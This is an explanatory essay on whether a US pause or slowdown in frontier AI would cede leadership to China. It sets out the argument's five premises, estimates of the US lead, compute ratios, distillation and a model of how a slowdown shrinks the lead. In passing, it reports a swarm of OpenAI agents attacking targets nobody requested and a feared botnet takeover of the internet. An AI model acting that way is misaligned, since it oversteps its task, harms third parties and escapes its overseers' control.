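# The China argument against pausing AI: who would lead, who would set the standards, and what racing risks

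## What is the argument that a pause would hand AI to China?

According to the China argument against pausing AI, if the United States stops or slows its development of advanced AI, China will move ahead and then write the rules for how the rest of the world uses it. American politicians, executives and military officers have made this argument since March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. They returned to it in September 2026, after the head of a leading American AI company proposed a slowdown.

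The argument fits some proposals better than others. A *pause* means not training AI systems more capable than those that already exist, either for a set time or until some condition is met. *Pacing* means developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, below maximum speed but without stopping. *Slowdown* covers both. A slowdown is *unilateral* if one country slows down alone, *mutual* if both countries do, and *conditional* if one country keeps to it only while the other does the same. None of these proposals would require switching off the chatbots people already use.

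In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues use "pacing" more narrowly. They would first specify the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or the spread of existing AI. The company could do this without reducing its total amount of work.

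"Rules" can also mean three different things. A *norm* is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not it is written into law. A *technical standard* is a documented specification for how a product or process should work. Members of a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), draft and approve it, and it is usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A *de facto standard* is a design that becomes standard because most people use it, without needing a committee's approval, as the QWERTY keyboard did. A country could have a lot of influence over one of these and little over the other two. People in this debate often say "standard" without making clear which kind they mean.

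### From the 2023 letter to "Winning the Race"

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange that quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. The letter does not mention China, but America would hardly be pausing alone if all key actors were included.

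Objections came within days. On 30 March, Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, warned a congressional subcommittee about the negative effects of pausing, MeriTalk reported. A week later Richards (2023), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said it was "safe to assume" that countries outside the democratic camp would ignore a pause and use the time to gain a strategic advantage. He cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and the release of a chatbot by the Chinese company Baidu. This evidence shows that China wanted to compete, but not what it would do if its main rival proposed to stop.

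The fullest early statement of the argument came at a hearing of a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 19 April 2023. Senator Mike Rounds said that the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead", and asked three witnesses whether anyone else would stop. According to the committee's transcript, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, wondered what would be different in "five months and 29 days" apart from the advantage ceded to the adversary. He thought a pause might have a bigger effect on the character of the AI itself. China had already said that generative models must display socialist characteristics and must not enable the overthrow of the state, and he did not want a model with those constraints to become, de facto, "the standard AI for the world". Josh Lospinoso, head of the cybersecurity company Shift5, expected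 that the US would also give up leadership on ethics and norms if it paused.

The third witness, Jason Matheny, president of the policy research institute RAND, was more guarded. He thought a verifiable international pause was "close to impossible", doubted that anyone knew how to use one well, and wanted democracies to lead on norms and standards. But he did not predict in his answer to Rounds that China would overtake the United States. Later in the hearing, he said the strongest argument for a pause was that American labs needed to fix their cybersecurity before adversaries stole the models they were building. The witnesses did not oppose regulation. Matheny asked for a licensing regime for large models, and Sankar said he would welcome a regulatory approach.

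By July 2025 the race was official US policy. The Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. Its first line, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, describes the United States as in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan's measures include reducing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI laws and increasing government purchasing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the plan as a way to lead the race by "setting the gold standard" for responsible technology.

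The meaning of winning changed, though. According to Transformer, officials under President Biden feared that China would be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and that whoever got there first would have a lasting advantage. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time of the plan, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which depends on sales and adoption. A halt to training new models would threaten that goal more slowly than the goal of reaching AGI first, because American companies could keep selling their existing products until better ones appeared.

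### Amodei's proposal and the answer from Washington

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

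His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that somebody independent can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
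3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Pacing in this sense "does not mean halting model training", he wrote. He also said a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because, much as Sankar argued then, it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks models are now capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways, so spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong.

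*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China permits. Slowing further, in his view, would let Chinese projects pass them and create a serious national security risk. To allow them to slow down more, he would restrict chip sales to China and guard American models against theft, which he believes could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

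President Trump responded the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, accepted that AI needed "some guardrails" but would not risk America's edge over China. Both remarks are in the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The top House Democrat, Hakeem Jeffries, called for action to slow the pace of development. Trump then went further and called the warnings "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. If the warnings are a hoax, the China argument is hardly needed, because a slowdown that removes no danger would not justify any loss.

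Sacks told the AI companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission and that he would support them if they did. This is hard to reconcile with the China argument, because if every leading American lab slowed down voluntarily, the country would lose as much ground to China as it would under a law requiring a pause.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's position is harder to pin down. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). His starkest remark, that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, came on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, and Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* took it to be aimed at opponents of data centres. When he responded to the slowdown call itself, before a House committee on 15 September,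 he spoke mostly about liability rather than China. He accused the labs of wanting exemption from liability in return for slowing down (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). The essay asks for much less than that, a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations between companies. By 3 October, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026), he was criticising AI "alarmism" while conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable.

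### The five premises

Speeches and op-eds tend to jump from "we pause" to "China wins". With the missing steps put back, the argument runs like this:

1. A pause slows the United States.
2. China does not slow down as much.
3. China therefore overtakes the United States.
4. The country in the lead sets the norms and standards for AI.
5. That outcome is worse than the danger the pause would have removed.

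The conclusion is that the United States should not pause. In this form, the argument fails if any of its five premises is false, so it can be weak even if each premise is likely. Someone who gives each premise a four-in-five chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all five are true at about one in three.

The first claim depends on what a pause stops. A halt to all training above GPT-4's level would have directly stopped frontier training. The reallocation that Fist and colleagues describe might hardly slow frontier progress. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that pacing may slow the US little or not at all overall.

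Defenders of the second premise usually assume it, as Richards did. Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told the House committee that Chinese models "distill from the US models", which is a reason to doubt part of the premise. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese developers gain much of their speed that way, a halt in America would slow them too, because they would soon run out of better models to copy.

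The third, that China would overtake the US, can't be assessed without knowing the length of the pause and the size of the American lead. People usually state the lead as the number of months since the US frontier was where the best Chinese model is now. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is eight months, the US halts for six, and China keeps moving at the previous American pace. When the halt ends, China is still behind by about two months of American progress at full speed. If the US instead ran at half speed, China would need sixteen months to catch up. China would overtake the US during a full halt if the halt lasted more than eight months, or if the lead were less than six months to begin with.

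The fourth premise moves the argument from technology to politics. Anthropic asserts something close to it when it writes that the democracies "can shape the rules and norms" if they lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country must lead on, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model turns into domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and much else also matter. Different countries may also lead in different areas. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, points out that users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download and modify, three billion times in six months. He concludes that China already leads in open models, even though American companies are ahead at the frontier. If de facto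 standards follow use, China could set them even if the US has the most capable models.

The last premise is a comparison that depends on four things: how bad a Chinese lead would be, how much likelier a pause would make it, how bad an AI disaster would be, and how much a pause would reduce the chance of one. Bessent's "nothing else would matter" is about the first, and Amodei's botnet is about the third. People who agree on how terrible both outcomes would be can still disagree about pausing, because they disagree about how much a pause would change the odds of each.

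If one of the argument's premises fails, part of the argument usually survives. If the United States stays ahead but by less, it has less room to be cautious later, and perhaps less to bargain with. If China overtakes the United States but doesn't get to write the standards, it could still gain militarily or commercially. And if the lead brings only some influence over norms, that influence is still worth having. I would call these drawbacks of a pause, to be weighed against its benefits. These weaker claims are easier to defend than the full argument, but someone could accept that a pause would shrink the US lead and still think it worthwhile. The claim that a pause would hand AI to China is meant to rule out that conclusion.

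### One country stopping, or both

This argument is about a unilateral pause, which advocates of a pause rarely ask for. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter repeatedly proposes a bilateral agreement with China, and an opponent keeps replying that China will not stop if America stops alone. The post also quotes three real advocates. The activist group PauseAI says it is primarily asking for an international pause under a treaty that includes China. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent, wants enough major powers to declare that they are willing to halt so that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, who spoke at a recent round of protests, wants conditional pauses, first by companies and then by the US and China. Calls for pacing can also involve both countries. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore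 Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed pacing as a subject for talks between the two governments.

To work against a mutual pause, the second premise has to become either "China would refuse" or "China would agree and then cheat". Possible refusal is a poor reason not to ask, because an American commitment conditional on China's would never take effect, and the US would have lost little beyond the effort of negotiating. Cheating is the serious objection, and its strength depends on how far a cheater could get before the other side noticed. Kumari reports that Amodei accepts this, and wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be so limited that a breach would bring no existential military advantage. A ban on certain dangerous uses might meet that standard. He considers a broad limit on the rate of AI development much harder, because the incentive to defect could be enormous.

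Still, the argument against a unilateral pause applies to a real proposal. Amodei's second step is a slowdown by democratic countries alone, without waiting for Beijing. He keeps it within the American lead, so he and Leavy, who thinks any slowdown is self-sabotage, disagree largely about the third premise, which concerns how much delay the lead can absorb.

### Who uses the argument, and for what

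People have used the same argument against much milder measures than a pause. Transformer collects three examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to safety-test powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI cited China in support of every proposal in its comments on what became the 2025 Action Plan, including looser copyright restrictions on training data. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who faces local opposition to a data centre he plans in Utah, has said that anyone who wants China to take over should "just stop building data centers", as Common Dreams' *The 'AI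 Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* recounts.

People also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Amodei cites it in favour of tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

Critics reply that the China threat serves the people who invoke it. An opinion piece in Common Dreams calls it a "performative manipulation" to justify an unpopular build-out. But Transformer grants that some advocates sincerely believe in the threat and have legitimate concerns. It also cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. An official came to believe that this was just a sales pitch.

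Stories like that are a good reason to check the facts that interested parties supply, but they do not show that any of the five premises is false. Both sides also face the charge of self-interest. Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and says that the labs are thinking of their own product liability when they ask to slow down. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risk.

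When people use the argument against ordinary regulation, a better way to test it is to put the specific regulation into the first premise. A six-month halt to frontier training by definition delays that training six months. A duty to test a finished model sets a developer back by however long the testing holds up the release, plus whatever work it diverts. Anyone who says such a duty would let China take the lead needs to estimate that delay and explain why it would be longer than the lead China has to make up.

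## How far ahead is the United States, and how much does Chinese AI depend on it?

The best Chinese AI models are about six months behind the best American ones, by a mid-range estimate. Estimates from 2026 range from under two months to about ten, so a six-month halt would erase the American lead under some estimates but not others.

The usual starting point is an average of seven months from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from exam design. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, each model has a capability *C*, and the model's expected result on the benchmark is

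score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases beyond that point. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models even if they were not tested on the same set of benchmarks.

For each day since 2023, Epoch then takes the best Chinese model and measures how long ago the leading American model was last no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, by then more than a year old. The gap grows by a day every day between Chinese releases. When Epoch's data end in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months.

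### Looking backward and looking forward

Epoch's figure, like most statements of the lead, is a *backward-looking* gap, which measures how long China took to match earlier American models. A *forward-looking* gap is how long China will take to match today's best American models. The two are the same if both countries improve at the same steady rate, but models arrive in jumps, and forecasting the forward-looking gap also means guessing how fast China will improve.

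In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated two gaps for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Its preliminary ECI score of 155.5 falls between those of two older OpenAI models, which gives a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched in April, has an estimated score of 161. If Moonshot stays on its own trend line, it will reach that score in late December 2026, a little over five months after scaling01 was writing in July. That gives a forward-looking gap of 8.6 months from Mythos Preview's launch. The forward-looking gap is the relevant one for a halt because it measures how long a frozen American frontier would stay ahead.

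These figures are less precise than they look. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. OpenAI's models improve by about 14.3 points a year on scaling01's trend line, so the interval covers more than three months of progress.

Comparing public release dates also understates the American lead if American labs routinely keep their best models in-house while Chinese labs release theirs quickly. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before its launch. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds two months to the American lead for this reason, though that is its writer's personal estimate.

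### Why the measurements disagree

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking skills. It compares closed models, which stay under their developers' control, with two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of early and mid 2025.

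The narrowing may not last. UK AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The first evidence since then comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the newest frontier models.

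Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, by contrast, describes the performance gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. According to The Next Web (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 had 1,464.

On the chess-style rating scale that Arena uses, the 39-point gap implies that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That margin is narrow, but it reflects the questions people happen to ask a chatbot, many of which both models can answer well. Expressing the gap as a percentage of a model's score makes little sense, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without any change in the models. The gap can't be converted into months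 either.

Public benchmarks may also understate China's lag, because anyone can read their questions and labs can train models on similar ones. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. SPAR (2026), a small research project, found that labs in both countries overstate their own scores by similar amounts, about five percentage points on average. The two findings are compatible, because independently rerunning a public benchmark will expose an inflated score but not training on similar questions.

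The choice of tests can also change how far behind a single model appears. Kimi K3 is about five months behind on ECI, but scaling01 puts it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of the research firm Artificial Analysis. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of that index, and Kimi K3 is very good at coding. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

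The China argument is about who reaches the most powerful systems first. Broad indices and private tests are better evidence on that question than Arena and Artificial Analysis, which are useful for choosing a model for everyday work. The indices and private tests put the US lead at five to ten months. A newer Epoch comparison, of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5, put it at six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

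### How much more compute does the United States have?

Much of the lead comes from compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Estimates of the American advantage range from 10:1 to 50:1, mostly because people count different things.

The lowest ratio comes from comparing individual companies. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined. This comparison leaves out Chinese technology giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance, so it's a poor guide to the gap between the two countries.

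The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the American lead in compute at 16 to 1. According to ChinaTalk, this ratio compares the compute available to the top American labs with that available to Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, uses the same ratio for the two countries' total AI computing power, which is a different quantity.

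80,000 Hours also reports that the United States *makes* about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. This ratio is 50 rather than 16 largely because Chinese labs use so much American compute. By the end of 2027, American chips will account for about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power.

Export controls are a large part of why China makes so few AI chips. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have stopped the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, from selling them to China. Since December 2024 American rules have also banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could find Chinese-made memory for only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips.

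Chinese companies still get computing power despite US export controls on chips. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits, and smugglers have relabelled banned chips with an invented brand. The biggest channel is renting, because Chinese companies have been able to rent chips in other countries that they are not allowed to buy. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers there and bring it home. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on such rentals in late 2026, and that Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it lost access to chips.

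Export controls explain only part of the compute gap. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, are also short of capital. By 80,000 Hours' figures, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Lifting the controls would therefore narrow the gap but not close it.

Any ratio between countries' chip supplies also doesn't show how each country divides its chips among projects. A government could in principle pool its whole national supply for one project, while American labs compete with each other for chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* considered a case in which China pools almost all its compute by 2027 and the United States pools almost none, and still found an American lead.

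### Distillation and the other ways to follow

With ten or sixteen times the compute, the United States ought to lead by more than six months. The most common explanation, which Bessent gave the House committee, is that Chinese labs distil American models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that distillation has many legitimate uses, such as turning a developer's own large model into a smaller one. The dispute is about *adversarial* distillation, in which a company distils a rival's model against the rival's wishes.

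Distillation saves compute because the stronger model has already done the compute-intensive work. Frontier labs increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. A distiller can skip much of this trial and error by collecting the stronger model's solutions, ideally with the reasoning that led to them.

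Chinese companies have done this on a large scale, if Anthropic's reports are right. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* recounts that by September Anthropic was accusing five companies of taking more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million of them to Alibaba. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, into smaller models.

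Anthropic has an interest here, since it wants Congress to outlaw the practice. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek, but it is also a competitor. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, provided better evidence in July 2026, when he told staff that the company would not distil other firms' models and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate that. He also argued that a company that copies Claude can keep closing the gap but will struggle to overtake Claude.

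Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical. Most distillation is routine work that several models could do, such as cleaning up existing data. The newsletter calls the impact "very mixed", based on Anthropic's account of what the three labs did with Claude, though nobody outside the labs knows how much use went undetected.

Distillation is only one form of *fast-following*, the ways a developer benefits from being behind a leader. Researchers read published methods and talk to each other. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, several labs built their own within months. Specialised training data and practice environments get much cheaper a few months after the leaders buy them. Spies can steal research secrets or the trained model itself. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close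 behind one another.

American labs are now trying to prevent distillation, in which rivals train on their models' answers. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90–99% fall in the data that distillers collect, but it expects them to find ways around the new defences. Hiding the reasoning does less to protect coding skill, because when a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see every step, and a rival can train on those steps. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs appear to have copied most in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself, and this is also where they are closest to the American frontier.

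### Thirteen months, less six and a half

IFP has tried to put a number on what distillation is worth. As ChinaTalk recounts it, the estimate goes like this:

1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs.
2. Given how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China.
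4. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch and others observe.

Suppose each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead. A 16-to-1 advantage is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to 3.25 months per doubling. The 6.5 months recovered through distillation then equal two doublings, or a fourfold increase in compute, which matches 80,000 Hours' description of distillation as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. On the same assumption, changing the ratio from 16 to 1 to 10 to 1 would reduce the lead from compute alone only from 13 months to about 11.

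Other data provide a rough check on IFP's figure of 13 months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Two ways of combining the data give halving times of 2 and 2.9 months. A lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute needs four halvings, which would take 8 to 12 months. That is a little under IFP's figure, as expected if some of the models in the data were already copying stronger ones.

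The 6.5-month figure rests on weaker evidence. IFP calibrated it against DeepSeek's own experiments, which used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%, though one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. But DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of R1's reasoning. A lab that distils Claude sees less of its reasoning and has to get past Anthropic's defences.

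The compute saved by distillation also varies between tests. Epoch found severalfold savings on a set of graduate-level science questions and savings of a hundredfold or more on a mathematics test. Ho considers a wider range of evidence and makes a "weak" guess that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. This agrees with IFP's fourfold figure, but it isn't independent confirmation because Ho relies partly on the same R1 experiments. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft has estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation.

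The figures also add up too neatly. If distillation accounts for the entire difference between 13 months and 6.5, then published research, cheaper data, theft and Chinese ingenuity contribute nothing to it. And if American labs have two extra months of progress in-house, the true lead is nearer nine months, and all forms of fast-following together would shorten the lead by about four. ChinaTalk's writer suspects that they shorten it by more than 6.5 months, which would require the lead without them to be longer than 13.

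The main rival explanation for the Chinese labs' position is their own efficiency. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese labs lead the world in research on making models more efficient. If they owe their position mostly to such work, they depend less on American models than IFP thinks, and cutting off their access to those models would slow them less.

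Ho doubts that labs with little compute can out-invent labs with a lot of it. Finding a better algorithm takes many experiments, which use up compute, and OpenAI and Google developed most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models. Chinese labs also publish much of their work, so American labs can adopt their methods and apply them to far more chips. R1's low cost is ambiguous evidence because DeepSeek built it after o1 had shown that the approach worked. Efficiency probably explains some of the missing months. There isn't enough evidence to say with any confidence how many are due to efficiency and how many to copying, but without fast-following the lead would plausibly be about a year.

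### Electricity, talent, data and adoption

Even people who accept that China is behind often claim that some other advantage will help it overtake the United States. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, calls these claims the "but China" bundle. On a trip to Washington, she met people who wanted a bigger US lead before slowing down. She asked them how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks this is because they worry less about measured capabilities than about advantages they assume China has.

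China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China generates less per person. The per-person comparison is a weak point, because data centres need spare capacity on the grid. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* says China has that capacity. Qian's stronger point is that electricity is no use without chips. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.

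*Talent.* More than half of the world's top AI researchers studied in China as undergraduates, and some prominent ones have returned from the United States to run Chinese labs. Qian answers with a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. The best reply is that fewer people are coming. Stanford's report found that the migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, according to The Next Web. Both findings can be true, since the first covers researchers already in the United States and the second covers new arrivals. The drop in arrivals would be a serious problem for the United States over a decade, but would make little difference during a slowdown of six months or a year.

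*Data.* Labs in both countries start from much the same, mostly Western, internet, despite the claim that China's surveillance system and huge internet companies give it more to train on. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share the data they hold. Further gains increasingly come from specialised data made for later stages of training, and Qian considers the industry that makes it much less developed in China. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that labs inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business, so they have less need for distillation (training on another model's outputs). That may be true of ByteDance, but Alibaba's own data were not enough if it really exchanged 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

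*Adoption.* China could also adopt AI faster than the United States, both in factories and on phones, and its open-weight models are already very widely used abroad. Users bring in money and feedback, which can help a lab improve its models. But labs struggle to earn much from a model that anyone can download for free, and serving customers uses the same scarce chips as training. After Moonshot launched Kimi K2 in July 2025, it had to acknowledge complaints that the model was slow.

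Qian's answers are strongest for the next few years, while chips remain the main constraint. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is far less sure about what happens after that, because China's chip production may catch up. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the specifications of Chinese chips are already improving, but developers still avoid the chips when they can because the software is unreliable. If China fixed the software and could make such chips in large numbers, its electricity and engineers would matter much more than they do now.

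## What would an American slowdown do to that lead?

If China carried on at full speed, a seven-month lead would last seven months in a full American pause and fourteen months if American labs worked at half speed. If half of Chinese labs' speed came from following American labs, the Chinese labs would slow down too, and the lead would last twice as long in each case.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be during a slowdown, not how large it is now. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States, which includes smuggled chips as well as fast-following. An American slowdown would leave the homegrown part alone and reduce much of the rest.

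### How quickly the lead would shrink

Suppose the lead is *L* months of progress at normal speed. American labs run at a fraction *r* of that speed, so *r* is 0 in a full pause and 0.5 at half speed. A share *a* of China's speed is its own, and the rest rises and falls with American speed. China then moves at *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*, and each month the lead shrinks by

a + (1 − a)r − r = a(1 − r)

It runs out after *L* / (*a*(1 − *r*)) months. For a lead of seven months, this gives:

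| American speed | China's own share of its speed (*a*) | Lead left after 6 months | Lead runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 1 | 1 month | 7 months |
| Full pause | 0.75 | 2.5 months | 9.3 months |
| Full pause | 0.5 | 4 months | 14 months |
| Half speed | 1 | 4 months | 14 months |
| Half speed | 0.75 | 4.8 months | 18.7 months |
| Half speed | 0.5 | 5.5 months | 28 months |

This is only an illustration because the values of *a* are assumptions, though 0.5 fits ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind and would be thirteen or fourteen behind if they couldn't follow American labs. Suppose their own work alone would leave them fourteen months behind, and following halves that gap. If American labs paused completely, Chinese labs would reach the frozen frontier through their own work after fourteen months, as in the table.

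Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that the people she met in Washington want to widen the lead with stricter export controls and measures against distillation. On the assumptions above, only the export controls would give the United States longer before China overtook it, because limiting chips slows China's own work. If Chinese labs could no longer follow at all, the lead would grow to fourteen months, but all of China's speed would then be its own, so a full pause would still use up the lead in fourteen months. The United States would have a larger lead during the pause, though, with eight months left after half a year instead of four.

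The model also assumes that Chinese labs would slow down as soon as American labs did, but a pause would leave them with about seven months of American progress that they had not yet matched. If they kept absorbing it at the usual rate, they would catch up after seven months and only then have to rely on their own work. Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare Chinese labs to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. On this view, China could not pass the United States until after fourteen months of a full pause.

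Some American help would continue during a pause. Smuggled chips would still arrive, and Chinese engineers could still use existing American AI models to write code. This help doesn't depend on American speed, so *a* must include it, which makes *a* larger than the purely homegrown share. China might respond to a pause by spending more or by slowing down itself, and the model doesn't account for either.

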